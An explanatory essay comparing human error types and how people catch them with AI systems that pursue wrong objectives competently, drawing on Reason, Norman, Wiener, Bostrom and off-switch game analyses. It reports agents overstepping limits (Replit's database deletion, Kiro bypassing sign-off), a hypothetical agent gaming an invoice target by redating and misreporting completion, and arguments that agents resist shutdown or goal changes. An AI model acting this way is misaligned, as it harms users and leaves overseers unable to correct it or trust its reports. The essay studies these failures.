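# How AI errors differ from human errors: wrong objectives, lapses of attention, and how each is caught

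## Slips, mistakes and wrong objectives

Psychologists and engineers in the long-established field of human factors study why pilots, nurses, plant operators and people at home do things they did not mean to do. Many of the errors they describe begin with wandering attention, a forgotten step or tiredness. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems can also fail in another way, by carrying out each step quickly and correctly towards a goal that nobody wanted. Researchers disagree about how typical this is of AI and how far people do the same. The answer matters because a check that catches typing errors may miss a wrong plan that is carried out well.

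The matter has grown more pressing since AI models began to work as agents, which use tools to take a series of actions with little or no human input between them. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 695 documented incidents in which a deployed agent failed the people who used or encountered it. In July 2025 a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a founder's live database during a freeze on all changes. The same year Amazon's agent Kiro, assigned to fix a bug, bypassed the two-person sign-off for changes to live systems and took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about thirteen hours. Most people would call both events errors, but calling something an error requires a standard to judge it against.

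### Whose intention?

To call an action an error is to compare it with an intention. *Error Messages* (Darby, 2014) reports a working definition from *A Life in Error* by the psychologist James Reason, whose classification of errors is among the best known. Reason defines an error as planned activity, mental or physical, that misses its goal for reasons other than chance. The outcome alone does not settle whether someone erred, because chance can affect it too. A pedestrian struck by falling space debris while crossing the street has made no error, despite not reaching the other side, and a golfer can slice a ball and still reach the green if it bounces off a tree.

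The definition leaves open whose plan and whose goal count. Blavier, Rouy and colleagues (2005), in *Prospective issues for error detection*, note that the norm from which an error departs can be internal to the person or external. The difference hardly matters for someone making tea at home. But an employee and an employer have different aims, and an AI agent involves more parties: the company that trained it, the user who gave the instruction, and whoever is affected by the result. Wang and colleagues point out that in the Kiro case, the people who lost the service had never dealt with the agent. The agent may also have an objective, meaning whatever it is actually working to bring about, whether or not anyone intended it.

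### How a clerk goes wrong

Suppose an office wants fewer unpaid invoices older than 60 days, because it is least likely to collect old debts. It gives the job to a tired clerk.

A slip is a correct plan carried out wrongly, usually through inattention. For example, a customer pays £1,850 and the clerk types £1,580, so a settled invoice stays open. In *Categorization of Action Slips*, Norman (1981) examined roughly 1,000 incidents and sorted slips by where in the action they arise. A person may misread the situation or form too vague an intention, activate the wrong routine, or start a routine at the wrong moment or not at all. In one of his examples, a driver means to stop at the fish shop but follows the well-practised route home and arrives without fish.

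Reason's research on error grew out of a slip of this sort. As Darby retells it, he was about to put tea in the pot when his cat howled for food, and he spooned cat food into the teapot. In *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, a chapter of his book *The Human Contribution* (2008), Reason estimates that about 40 per cent of absent-minded slips are intact habits that belong to some other activity. They happen mostly in familiar surroundings and during well-practised tasks, so they are a side effect of skill more than a sign of incompetence. Fatigue makes slips more likely, but rested people also make them and tired people often do not.

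The clerk also means to send a second reminder on Thursday but forgets. This is a lapse, in which a person forgets a correct plan or one of its steps. Lapses happen because people have to remember most intentions until the right time and place to act on them, and they forget some in the meantime.

On Friday the clerk grants a customer an early-payment discount that the office withdrew last year. The arithmetic is right and the clerk enters the figure carefully. This is a mistake, because the clerk carried out the plan as intended but the plan was wrong. Norman left such cases out of his catalogue because errors in setting goals, making decisions and solving problems are not slips. Medicine usually groups slips and mistakes together. According to the literature review in *What do family physicians consider an error?*, the most common definition in medical writing is the one that the US Institute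 of Medicine adapted from Reason, which covers errors of both execution and planning.

Reason divided mistakes further using the work of Jens Rasmussen, an engineer at Denmark's Risø National Laboratory. Rasmussen's *Skills, Rules, and Knowledge* (1983) describes three levels of performance. At the skill level, practised movements run without conscious control, as in riding a bicycle. At the rule level, a person recognises a familiar kind of situation and applies a stored rule. At the knowledge level, no stored rule fits, so the person has to state the goal, devise a plan and test it, often mentally, against their understanding of how the system works. Slips and lapses occur at the skill level, and mistakes occur at the rule and knowledge levels. The withdrawn discount is a rule-based mistake. A clerk who had never met a bankrupt customer and reasoned out a wrong procedure would make a knowledge-based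 one. In Reason's hospital examples, a physician who writes 5 milligrams instead of 0.5 has slipped, while one who applies the wrong formula when adjusting an antibiotic for a patient with kidney trouble has made a rule-based mistake. A junior doctor who does not know that the dose needs adjusting has made a knowledge-based mistake.

A violation is a deliberate departure from a rule or procedure. The clerk knows that a supervisor must approve every payment plan, but skips the approval to save an hour. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, says violations are rarely malicious and usually come from a wish to get the job done. In Reason's account of the 1986 Chernobyl disaster, as Darby summarises it, a slip left the reactor running at too low a power, and the operators, unable to raise it, committed a violation by knowingly continuing their test.

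Slips, lapses and mistakes all fall short of what the person wanted, but a violation may achieve exactly that and break only somebody else's rule. HSE cautions that an error may be hard to classify as a slip or a mistake, and may have several causes at once.

### How an AI system comes to have an objective

These terms can describe software without a theory of machine minds. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) uses "cognitive errors" to mean observable flaws in an agent's behaviour, such as overlooking a critical input, without assuming that the agent thinks as a person does. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) also describes goals in terms of behaviour. A model's behaviour is consistent with a goal if an observer can view it as performing that task well, even if the model does not represent the goal internally or desire it. The same behaviour can therefore fit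 several goals equally well, and those goals may call for different behaviour only when circumstances change.

An AI system can acquire an objective in several ways. The simplest is for a user or company to write down what the system should do. In reinforcement learning, a reward function scores what the model does, and the training algorithm adjusts the model so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more frequent. The system can also pick up a habit from examples. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a large language model, ten sample dialogues about evaluating expressions such as x + y − 3. Each sample had exactly two unknowns, and the model's part was to ask for their values before answering. Gopher then correctly handled expressions with one unknown and with three. But when asked to evaluate 6 + 2, which has none, it kept to the habit of asking at least one question and replied "What's 6?",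 even though the prompt told it to give the value once it knew all the variables.

People acquire some of their rules in a loosely similar way. In Rasmussen's account of rule-based behavior, a person often has no explicit goal in mind, and rules persist because they worked before.

A single system can have three objectives that differ. The intended objective is what the designers or users have in mind. The written objective is what they put into the instruction, the reward or the performance measure. The pursued objective is the one that best describes what the system does. Shah and colleagues, following earlier work, call these the ideal, design and revealed objectives. When the written objective differs from the intended one, the fault is misspecification, which *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) defines as a mistake by the designer. That paper uses "specification" broadly, to include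 the training environment and the learning algorithm. When the written objective is correct but the system pursues a different one, the fault is called goal misgeneralization. The system has learned an objective that matched the intended one in training but departs from it in new situations.

Capable designers write down the wrong objective partly because the right one is hard to measure. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), an early list of research problems about AI accidents, covers both objective functions that are wrong and those that are impractical to evaluate often. Designers usually respond by using a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what they want, such as a test score or a count of closed cases.

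A proxy nearly always differs somewhat from the thing it stands for, but *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that the difference alone does not prove a defect. Let π be a way of behaving, G_H(π) its expected value by the stated human objective and G_S(π) its expected value by the specified criterion. The difference between G_S and G_H is a defect if optimising G_S can select a π that violates the intended requirements. Whether it can depends on the task, the environment and the available actions.

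### The agent and the invoices

The office now hands the job to an AI agent with access to the accounting system and tells it to reduce the number of unpaid invoices older than 60 days to zero. The agent finds forty, cancels each one and reissues it to the same customer for the same amount, with today's date. It checks the count again, finds zero and reports that the task is complete, although no money has come in. The office can no longer see which debts are old, and slow payers have gained two months. If the agent is still running when the new invoices pass 60 days, it will reissue them again.

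A week of telephoning customers might settle fifteen of the debts, which raises both G_H and G_S, as defined above, and leaves the count at twenty-five. Redating raises G_S to its maximum within minutes but leaves G_H unchanged or lowers it. A clerk with only a telephone could have worked to the same written target without harm, but the target became dangerous when the office gave it to a system that could edit dates.

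The agent's error is hard to place in Reason's classification, which sorts errors by whether there was a prior intention to act, whether the actions went as planned, and whether they achieved the desired outcome. If the agent's objective counts as its intention, the answer to all three questions is yes. It had a target, it skipped no invoice and mistyped no amount, and the count is zero. By that measure, it made no slip, lapse or mistake. The third answer is no only if "desired outcome" means what the office wanted, which was payment.

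A wrong-objective error is an action that serves the objective being pursued when that objective is not the one intended. If the shortcut also earns a high score in training or testing, researchers call it reward hacking. The manager, however, did make a mistake in Reason's sense, because the instruction went out as planned but the plan was inadequate.

Checking its work against the count would not help the agent either. Norman saw the same limit in people. A person notices a slip by comparing the act with the intention, so if the intention itself is wrongly specified, the comparison won't reveal the error. He describes a driver who wanted a passenger to adjust the mirror but said "window". The driver repeated the request through several rounds of confusion, apparently monitoring whether the word came out properly and never whether it was the right word. In the invoice case, an error signal,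 the mismatch between what was intended and what is happening, could arise only if the agent compared its work with something other than the count, such as the bank balance.

Redated invoices alone do not prove a wrong objective, however. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* argues that investigators should trace a failure to specification, learning, execution or some interaction of these before they blame the objective. An agent that confused two date fields would leave similar errors through bad execution. If an agent kept redating invoices after the office told it to collect the money, that would point to something it learned in training. An agent might also act inconsistently, redating invoices on one run and writing polite letters to customers on the next run of the same job. Repeating the job with the same instruction and with altered ones would help to distinguish these cases.

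Views differ on which of these patterns is typical of AI. One view is that people err mainly through failures of attention, memory or energy, many of which they notice, while an AI system typically pursues a wrong objective skillfully and detects no mistake. Another is that AI errors mostly vary from run to run, with no stable objective behind them. A third is that people and AI systems fail in much the same ways, since people also pursue proxies for their goals and AI systems also lose track of what they were doing.

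## Which errors people catch in themselves, and how

Psychologists have tested the claims that people err through lapses of attention and that they notice many of their errors. They have measured how often people go wrong when they are bored, interrupted or tired, and how many errors people then find without help. How many they find varies a good deal with the kind of error and with how soon its effects appear.

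### Attention and fatigue

During the Second World War, British radar operators searching for submarines missed more faint signals the longer they were on watch. The psychologist Norman Mackworth reproduced the problem with a pointer that moved round a blank dial in one-second steps and occasionally jumped twice the usual distance. Volunteers watched it for up to two hours and were asked to press a key at each double jump. In results published in 1948, their detection rate fell by 10 to 15 per cent within about half an hour and then declined more slowly, even though they understood the task throughout.

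In *A diary study of action slips in healthy individuals*, 189 volunteers recorded an average of 6.4 slips each in a week, and those who felt more stressed did not record more. Alexander (1998), in *Error Types and Related Error Detection Processes in the Aviation Domain*, analysed 245 confidential reports from airline crews about their own errors. Inattention contributed to 89 per cent of the lapses and 80 per cent of the slips, but only 39 per cent of the mistakes. Interruptions, for example by a flight attendant, led to 20 of the lapses and none of the slips. Reason's explanation, in *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, is that people who return to a task after an interruption may think they had got further than they had, and so skip a step.

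Tiredness makes all of this worse. In *Fatigue, Alcohol and Performance Impairment* (1997), Drew Dawson and Kathryn Reid tested the hand-eye coordination of 40 people while keeping them awake for 28 hours, and on another occasion while giving them alcohol every half hour. After 17 hours awake, they performed about as badly as at a blood alcohol level of 0.05 per cent, the legal limit for drivers in many countries, and after 24 hours about as badly as at 0.10 per cent.

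Inattention accounts for most slips and lapses, but fatigue also affects planning. In a 2004 trial at a Boston hospital, Christopher Landrigan and colleagues compared interns in intensive care on two schedules, a traditional one with shifts of 24 hours or more and one without such long shifts. On the traditional schedule, the interns made 36 per cent more serious errors overall and 5.6 times as many serious errors of diagnosis. A wrong diagnosis is usually a mistake in Reason's sense, because the doctor carries out the treatment as planned but for the wrong condition.

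### Errors that stop halfway

The quickest self-correction happens before the error is visible. In a typical experiment, a person presses a button with the left or right thumb according to the colour of a light, as fast as possible, while electrodes record the thumb muscles. Rochet, Spieser and colleagues (2013), in *Detecting and correcting partial errors*, note that about 15 to 20 per cent of correct responses begin with a small burst of activity in the wrong thumb, too weak to press the button. In these cases, which researchers call partial errors, the person begins the wrong response but suppresses it in time.

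The brain reacts to a wrong response before the response is complete. Vidal, Burle and Hasbroucq (2020), in *Errors and Action Monitoring*, describe an electrical wave, the error negativity, which begins about 35 milliseconds after the wrong muscle becomes active and before the button goes down. A smaller wave accompanies correct responses, so the monitoring seems to run all the time. The wave also appeared in a patient whose damaged nerves no longer carried feeling from her movements, so it could not have depended on feeling the thumb move. Vidal and colleagues conclude that the brain can compare a command with a simulation of the command's expected effects. People asked to correct the errors that get through do so quickly, taking 179 milliseconds on average in one experiment, less than half the time they needed for an ordinary correct response.

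People are mostly unaware of this. When Rochet and colleagues asked participants after every trial whether they had made a partial error, participants reported only about a third of their partial errors, though they almost never reported one that had not happened. People do much better with completed errors in these tasks, correcting more than 95 per cent.

People stop a smaller share of their wrong starts when they hurry. In work that Vidal and colleagues review, the share fell from 93 per cent when participants aimed for accuracy to 71 per cent when they aimed for speed. Children aged 8 or 12 made nearly three times as many errors as 20-year-olds because they made more wrong starts, but they stopped about the same share of them (76 per cent, against 74 for the adults). An error rate on its own is therefore little guide to how well someone monitors their own work.

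These are tiny errors in simple tasks. The monitoring system can only compare a response with the rule as the participant has understood it, so someone who had learned the colours the wrong way round would presumably press the wrong button without sensing any conflict.

### Noticing a finished error

The tired clerk in the earlier example typed £1,580 for a payment of £1,850. In *Detection of Everyday Errors* (1994), the psychologist Abigail Sellen used nearly 600 errors recorded in diaries to work out how people discover mistakes like this.

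The clerk may notice an error from the action itself. Typists can often tell without looking at the screen that they have hit a wrong key. In other cases a person carries on with a familiar routine while thinking about something else, and notices the error only when their attention returns to what they had meant to do.

If the clerk notices nothing wrong with the action itself, they may still catch the error from its outcome, when the customer's account comes out £270 short. Blavier and colleagues explain that this works only if the clerk expected a particular result, can see the actual one, is paying attention to it, and connects the difference with something they did. People also look for errors they know they are prone to, such as writing last year's date in January.

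People sometimes notice an error because something blocks their next step, as when the wrong key will not turn in a lock. Sellen calls such a block a limiting function. The clerk's software might reject a payment that does not match an invoice. In one of Alexander's reports, a first officer realised he was using the wrong mode only after the flight computer had twice rejected his entry.

If none of that works, another person may point out the error. Here, the customer would ring to ask why they received a reminder for a bill they had paid.

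Alexander reports that the 75 people in Sellen's diary study discovered 39.5 per cent of the errors from the outcome, 11.2 per cent from the action and 7.6 per cent because something blocked them. Another person had to step in for 15.6 per cent. The remaining 26.2 per cent were lapses, which Sellen set aside because people discover them differently, usually when something reminds them of what they had meant to do.

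On these figures, people seem fairly good at catching their own errors, but a diary cannot include an error that nobody noticed. Direct observation can show a much lower rate of detection. Alexander describes a 1962 hospital study by Barker in which an observer recorded 93 medication errors by nine nurses, who noticed none of them. More than a third were doses that the nurse had not given by the time the next was due. Scaled up to a year, the count came to about 51,000 errors in a hospital where staff had filed 36 reports. A forgotten dose leaves nothing unusual to see, and when the patient did badly, staff blamed the illness. Blavier and colleagues also describe omissions as the hardest errors to detect, even though the person had the right plan.

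### Why a mistake feels like success

The clerk can catch the mistyped amount by comparing the act with the intention, as Norman described, but this doesn't reveal the error with the withdrawn discount, which the clerk meant to grant. Sellen and other researchers conclude that people discover mistakes only through the outcome, an obstacle or another person. Reason, quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation, says mistakes can go unnoticed for long periods and that people may dispute them even after detection, because it is not always obvious what the ideal plan would have been.

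Hawaii's false missile alert of January 2018 shows how a request for confirmation can fail to catch an error. The employee who sent the alert believed that an attack was under way. UXmatters' *Designing with the Mind in Mind* (2020) points out that, from his point of view, sending it was a mistake and not a slip. A request for confirmation catches people who have pressed the wrong button, but he had pressed the one he meant to press. The US Federal Communications Commission later criticised the software because it let a single employee both issue and confirm a real alert, and because drills and real alerts used the same screens and wording.

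Several studies report that people find more of their own mistakes than one might expect if mistakes produce no internal signal. Allwood (1984) had 16 people think aloud while they solved two statistics problems. Rizzo and colleagues (1987) had 16 people search a database, who found 1,097 of their 1,277 errors. SKYbrary's *Human Error Types* (2024), an entry in an aviation safety reference, gives averages without citing the studies they come from. The table compares these results, with the laboratory figures as Alexander reports them.

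| Errors that people found themselves | Slips and lapses | Rule-based mistakes | Knowledge-based mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allwood, statistics problems | 87% | 52% | not given |
| Rizzo and colleagues, searches of varying complexity | 84% | 86% | 82% |
| Rizzo and colleagues, repeated searches of one record | 95% | 94% | 68% |
| SKYbrary, average detected | 86% | 73% | 70% |
| SKYbrary, detected and corrected | about 70% | about 50% | about 25% |

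How people found their errors explains much of the puzzle. In the searches of varying complexity, Rizzo's participants recognised 72 per cent of their slips and lapses directly, but only 15 per cent of their knowledge-based mistakes. For another 57 per cent of those mistakes, a strange result first made them suspicious. A badly conceived database search returns the wrong records within seconds, and a wrong statistical method may give an absurd answer. Because these tasks gave results so quickly, participants could find their mistakes even when their actions matched their plans. The high detection rates should not carry over to work where the results arrive months later or look the same whether the plan was good or bad.

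People can also catch some of their own mistakes because they hold more than one intention. Blavier and colleagues note that someone who calls an intention to mind before acting on it may realise that it clashes with something they had already arranged. Halfway through granting the discount, the clerk might remember a memo about withdrawing it. Another goal or piece of knowledge can expose a mistake this way, but only if the person thinks of it at the right moment.

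The widest gap in the table is in correction. By SKYbrary's figures, people correct about four-fifths of the skill-based errors they detect but only about a third of the knowledge-based ones. This makes sense because a typist who notices a wrong digit already knows the right one, while a person whose plan has failed still needs a better plan. Detection can also come too late. In August 1985, thirty-five people died after a traffic controller at Assier in France sent a train onto a single-track line at its scheduled time, although the train coming the other way was late and still on that line. Vidal and colleagues recount that he realised his error almost immediately but had no means of contacting the driver.

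Crews mostly file a report when something has visibly gone wrong, such as flying at the wrong altitude, so Alexander's airline reports leave out the slips that pilots corrected at once. Among the reported errors, the pilot who made the error detected it in only 24 per cent of cases, while air traffic control detected 53 per cent and the other crew member 19 per cent. Pilots caught no larger a share of their slips than of their mistakes, and relied heavily on other people to catch both. The missing slips explain why these results seem to contradict the laboratory findings.

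### When the picture does not change

People can recognize a mistake from its outcome only if they are prepared to interpret the outcome as a sign of one. *Behind Human Error* (Woods, Johannesen and colleagues, 1994) reviews research on fixation, in which people hold on to their first assessment of a situation despite later evidence against it. The first assessment is usually reasonable given what they knew at the time, but they do not revise it as the situation changes. Woods and colleagues see this pattern in several major accidents, including those at the Three Mile Island and Chernobyl nuclear plants.

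Fixation takes different forms. Some operators jump between explanations and never consider the right one. Others explain away each warning and carry on as if all were well. A third group repeats the same action or rechecks the same gauge, and these operators often notice that they are getting nowhere but do not change their approach. Their behavior is particularly hard to reconcile with the idea that error signals save people.

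Plan continuation is the same failure in action. A crew that has decided to land continues the approach in worsening weather when it should break off, partly because only abandoning the plan requires a new decision. A problem that absorbs the crew's attention can make this worse, because they may miss evidence that should change their minds. SKYbrary gives the classic example of a crew so preoccupied with a burned-out warning light that they did not notice they were descending into the ground, as happened to an Eastern Air Lines flight near Miami in 1972.

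In a flight simulation that Woods and colleagues describe, Fischer, Orasanu and Montvalo gave crews several problems that affected one another. The more effective crews kept track of how the problems were connected. The less effective ones traded one problem for another, did not prepare for what would come next and were more likely to run out of time, even though every problem had a written procedure. Marine engineers in a simulated supertanker control room behaved similarly, according to Alexander's account of a 1981 study. They tended to finish a task once the available evidence matched their expectations, without looking for contradictory evidence.

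Fixation has causes besides stubbornness. Control rooms produce many false alarms, and an operator who rethought the whole situation at each one would never form a coherent picture of it. Woods and colleagues treat fixation as a downside of habits that usually work. Some faults also mislead people by producing strong early signs of a more familiar problem and only weak later signs of the real one.

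Fixations are usually broken by another person. Woods and colleagues had earlier combined several studies of real and simulated nuclear emergencies and found that wrong assessments were caught and corrected mainly by crew members who came to the situation with a fresh point of view. Their review gives no counts, so the size of the effect is uncertain. A 1997 study by Doireau and colleagues, cited by Blavier and colleagues, also supports the value of an observer. It found that observers spotted other people's mistakes more easily than other people's slips, whereas people checking themselves usually find slips easier to spot. This is likely because an observer cannot see what the operator meant to do and may take a slip for a deliberate choice, while anyone who knows the job can recognize a bad plan. Doireau's observers were also more successful if they were experts and were watching at the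 time.

Simply giving finished work to a new reader achieves less. Shafto (2015), in *Proofreading in Young and Older Adults*, asked 48 people to correct passages with planted errors. They fixed 76 per cent of the spelling errors and 63 per cent of the grammatical ones, but only 39 per cent of the errors in meaning, such as "moon" for "sun". A reader can spot a misspelling from the word alone, but has to follow the meaning of the passage to notice a wrong word that is spelled correctly. When Shafto marked where the errors were, overall accuracy rose from 59 to 83 per cent, so finding them had been much of the difficulty.

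### Other reasons people hesitate

People sometimes avoid doing harm without identifying any error. One explanation is that they always pursue several goals, so when one line of action fails they can turn to another goal. Woods and colleagues describe a heart operation in which the patient's blood pressure dropped because a drug was being infused unintentionally. The team could not work out the cause, so they worked on raising the pressure, and happened to choose ideal drugs for counteracting the one they had overlooked. They turned their attention to the bags already on the infusion stand only when they were hanging a new one. Their wider aim of keeping the patient stable had protected the patient while they did not know the cause.

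But goals also compete. In another of their cases, surgeons and a nurse pressed the anaesthetist in charge one weekend to get through a list of waiting emergency operations. She assigned every available colleague, and herself, to them. That left nobody to begin anaesthesia if a major trauma case arrived. Such cases came in once or twice a week, and the hospital had to be ready to begin anaesthesia for them within ten minutes. None came that day, and the staff regarded the episode as typical.

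Written policies often fail to match the dilemmas people face at work, and shared norms are supposed to fill such gaps in instructions. An observation by the psychologist Kurt Lewin, repeated by Blavier and colleagues, is a small piece of evidence that people look past the wording of an instruction. Someone who intends to write to a friend, and then happens to phone, feels that the intention has been satisfied, because the point was to be in touch. This example concerns instructions people give themselves, however. A clerk would surely see that redating an invoice does not bring in any money, but might still do it for a manager who wanted a better count, since people also pursue bad targets knowingly.

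The evidence that working slowly helps is better. In the thumb-press experiments, people stopped a smaller share of their wrong starts when in a hurry. Outside the laboratory, slow work leaves a longer recovery interval, Woods and colleagues' term for the time between an error and its consequences. A clerk redating forty invoices by hand might take long enough for a colleague to ask why. Slowing down after an error is a less reliable safeguard. Vidal and colleagues report that people respond more slowly after an error but are not always more accurate, and can do worse if the next task arrives too soon.

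Accountability seems to both help and hinder the catching of errors. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), in *Accountability and Automation Bias*, found that people in a simulated flight task relied less blindly on an automated aid if they expected to answer for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. But the prospect of punishment gives people a reason to keep quiet. The reporting system that Alexander used waives penalties for many unintentional violations, and she calls this protection the main incentive to file a report.

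The best-known case of human hesitation combines several of these explanations. On 26 September 1983 Stanislav Petrov, a lieutenant colonel, was on duty at a Soviet early-warning centre near Moscow when the satellite system reported the launch of an American missile, followed by four more. His job was to pass warnings up the chain of command, but he reported a malfunction. He later said that a real first strike would have involved far more than five missiles, that he did not fully trust the new system, and that ground radar showed nothing. The satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected from clouds for launches.

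The warning system gave Petrov no indication of an error. In the few minutes he had, he found the mismatch by comparing the alert with what he knew about how a nuclear war would start. He knew the stakes, but by his own account he was never certain he was right. Woods and colleagues warn that people judge a decision by how it turned out, and Petrov might be remembered very differently if the missiles had been real. The employee in Hawaii also had to judge whether an attack was real, and he got it wrong. Petrov's superiors did little to encourage such independence, and they reprimanded him for failing to keep up the duty log during the alarm.

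## The view that AI pursues the wrong objective competently

Petrov could doubt the satellite warning because he compared it with other things he knew. According to a view that goes back at least to 1960, an AI system usually has nothing else to check its objective against. It pursues whatever objective it has, and if that objective is wrong, a more skilled system produces the wrong result sooner and more completely.

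### The purpose put into the machine

The mathematician Norbert Wiener founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) argued that, contrary to popular belief, machines can produce things people did not put into them. He pointed to checkers programs that learned from the record of earlier games. After 10 to 20 hours of play, they could beat the people who had programmed them, using tactics nobody had foreseen.

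Wiener compared the owners of such machines to people in stories about wishes. In "The Monkey's Paw", a man wishes on a talisman for £200 and gets it as compensation when machinery kills his son. Wiener also described a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, which might bankrupt its owner with unsaleable bottles before he learns he should have stopped it six months earlier. A machine trained on war games could win on points while sacrificing national survival. He warned that people who cannot interrupt a machine effectively must make certain beforehand that "the purpose put into the machine" is what they actually want.

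His argument depends on speed as well as purpose. A patient with ataxia may have healthy muscles and still fall over because they get no signals about where their limbs are. Similarly, a supervisor may have a working off switch but not know in time to use it. The factory runs perfectly by its own measure, so the signal that something is wrong has to come from outside, here from customers who do not buy the bottles.

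Arthur Samuel, who wrote IBM's checkers program, published a refutation in the same journal that year, denying that a machine could have a will of its own. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) cites it alongside Wiener's article. But the bottle factory example requires only a target that differs from what the owner wants and enough capacity to meet it, not a machine with a will.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom later generalized the separation of skill from purpose in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to an end. His orthogonality thesis holds that nearly any level of intelligence could in principle go with nearly any final goal, meaning one that an agent pursues for its own sake. A brilliant AI might care only about counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. Bostrom adds that such a goal would be easier to build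 into an AI than human-like values.

He also argues that agents with very different final goals would have reason to pursue some of the same intermediate goals, such as staying in operation. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, illustrated this with a robot sent for coffee: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." An agent would also have reason to prevent changes to its goal, because after a change it would do less to achieve the original one. If Bostrom is right, a capable agent with the wrong objective would lack an error signal and would also treat correction as an obstacle.

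### What happens to a value that the objective leaves out

Suppose the office with the unpaid invoices has 100 staff hours to divide between chasing debts (*a* hours) and looking after customers (*b* hours). The true value of the work is √*a* + √*b*, so each extra hour on either task adds less than the one before. The written objective includes only *a*.

An even split gives the highest possible true value, 14.14. Moving to 60 hours of chasing and 40 of customer care lowers it to 14.07, a loss of 0.07 that nobody would notice. The value falls to 12.65 at 90 and 10, and to 10 at 100 and 0. The last ten hours taken from customers account for 2.65 of the 4.14 lost, so most of the damage comes from the final stretch of optimisation, which a less thorough system might never reach.

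The result also depends on the starting point. If the office had begun with only 10 hours of chasing, the true value would have risen from 12.65 to 14.14 as the proxy went up. A manager who saw both figures improve for 40 hours would have had good reason to trust the proxy, even though it was about to stop tracking the true value.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a general version. In their model, a person cares about *L* attributes of the world, but a robot's objective includes only *J* < *L* of them. Resources are limited, so improving some attributes means reducing others. If the robot's optimisation settles at a final state, every attribute omitted from the objective ends at its lowest possible level. Otherwise, the robot could lower an omitted attribute further, use the freed resources to raise one in the objective, and increase its score.

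In the office example, the loss stops at 10 because customer care cannot fall below zero hours. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show when losses can grow without limit. For every number *u*, the set of physically possible states whose true value is at least *u* has to be compact, which means roughly that pushing the world too far in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. At least one omitted attribute must also be able to fall far enough. Some incomplete objectives are therefore fairly harmless, and the harm depends largely on how bad the neglected part of the world can get.

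One example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but its objective includes only the first two. True value rises at first, then levels off and drops quickly. The same happens whichever two attributes the objective includes.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also use their model to identify two remedies. The first is for the robot to leave every omitted attribute exactly as it was. Any gain in the proxy is then a real gain, though they admit that it is hard to protect a long list of things that nobody has written down. The second is for the person to revise the objective at regular intervals. This works if the robot does not waste resources and changes the world slowly enough for the person to keep up. The limit on speed is a mathematical version of Wiener's point.

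*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) is a theoretical study of objectives that score only outcomes, not the actions that lead to them. It compares two humanoid robots. One is controlled by an untrained network, so it falls over and lies there. The other is superintelligent and maximises an arbitrary score computed from its camera images, and it might rearrange the world into something unrecognisable. Under the paper's conditions, simple or random behaviour is safe and catastrophe results from competence. To make a fixed objective safe for a very capable agent, designers would have to supply an impractically large amount of information about what they want. Limiting the agent's capability by the right amount avoids catastrophe and still produces useful results.

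These conclusions depend on the strong assumptions that the agent knows its environment, that it optimises a fixed objective perfectly, and that doing serious harm takes skill. In one example from Marklund and colleagues, a coding agent for an electricity grid would struggle to get a single change accepted if it acted at random. But an agent with permission to delete a live database needs very little skill to do damage. Marklund and colleagues also acknowledge that most reward hacking described in earlier research was benign.

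### Why an uncertain system would ask first

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which Russell co-wrote, analyzes when a machine has a reason to check with a person before acting. The robot in the paper is meant to serve a person's preferences but does not know exactly what they are. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the robot off.

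Suppose a robot can take an action that is worth +10 to a person with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot waits and the person knows which case holds, the person will allow the action if it is good and block it if it is bad, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average.

In general, let *U* be the value of the action to the person and π(*U*) the probability that the person allows it. The robot's incentive to wait is

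Δ = E[π(*U*)*U*] − max{E[*U*], 0},

the value of waiting minus the value of the better alternative. In the example Δ is 6. The table shows what happens to it as the robot becomes more confident that the action is good, with the same payoffs. The last column supposes that the person gives the wrong answer a fixed share of the time, and shows how large that share can be before asking is no longer worthwhile.

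| Confidence that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of asking | Gain from asking (Δ) | Wrong answers at which the gain disappears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 6 | 6 | 43% |
| 90% | 7 | 9 | 2 | 18% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 0.2 | 2% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0% |

A robot that is certain of its objective gains nothing by asking whether it should do the job, so any drawback to asking, even a short delay, is enough to stop it from asking. It might still ask for facts, such as where the office keeps its records. The agent that redated the invoices was in this position if its objective was to lower the count. It could predict that redating them would bring the count to zero, and calling the manager could only slow it down.

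The pause also depends on the person judging well. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch. The more confident a robot is, the less human error it should tolerate. At 60 per cent confidence it still gains by consulting someone who is wrong two times in five, whereas at 99 per cent it should ignore anyone who is wrong more than about one time in fifty. That may be sensible if the confidence is justified, but an overconfident robot will ignore people when they could have corrected it.

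Designers cannot solve this by making the robot as uncertain as possible, because a robot with no idea what people want cannot choose anything useful to propose. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that extra uncertainty strengthens the robot's incentive to wait but, past a certain point, lowers the value it produces. The loss is greater when the robot has more actions to choose from.

Later work has shown how much the result depends on its assumptions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extended it to any beliefs and any pattern of human error. Rachel Freedman and Adam Gleave showed in 2022 that the main results hold only if giving feedback is no burden to the human. The philosopher Neth objects on more basic grounds in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (2025) that an AI agent might not value learning, and that even one that does might not be certain that the person's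 response would reveal their actual preferences.

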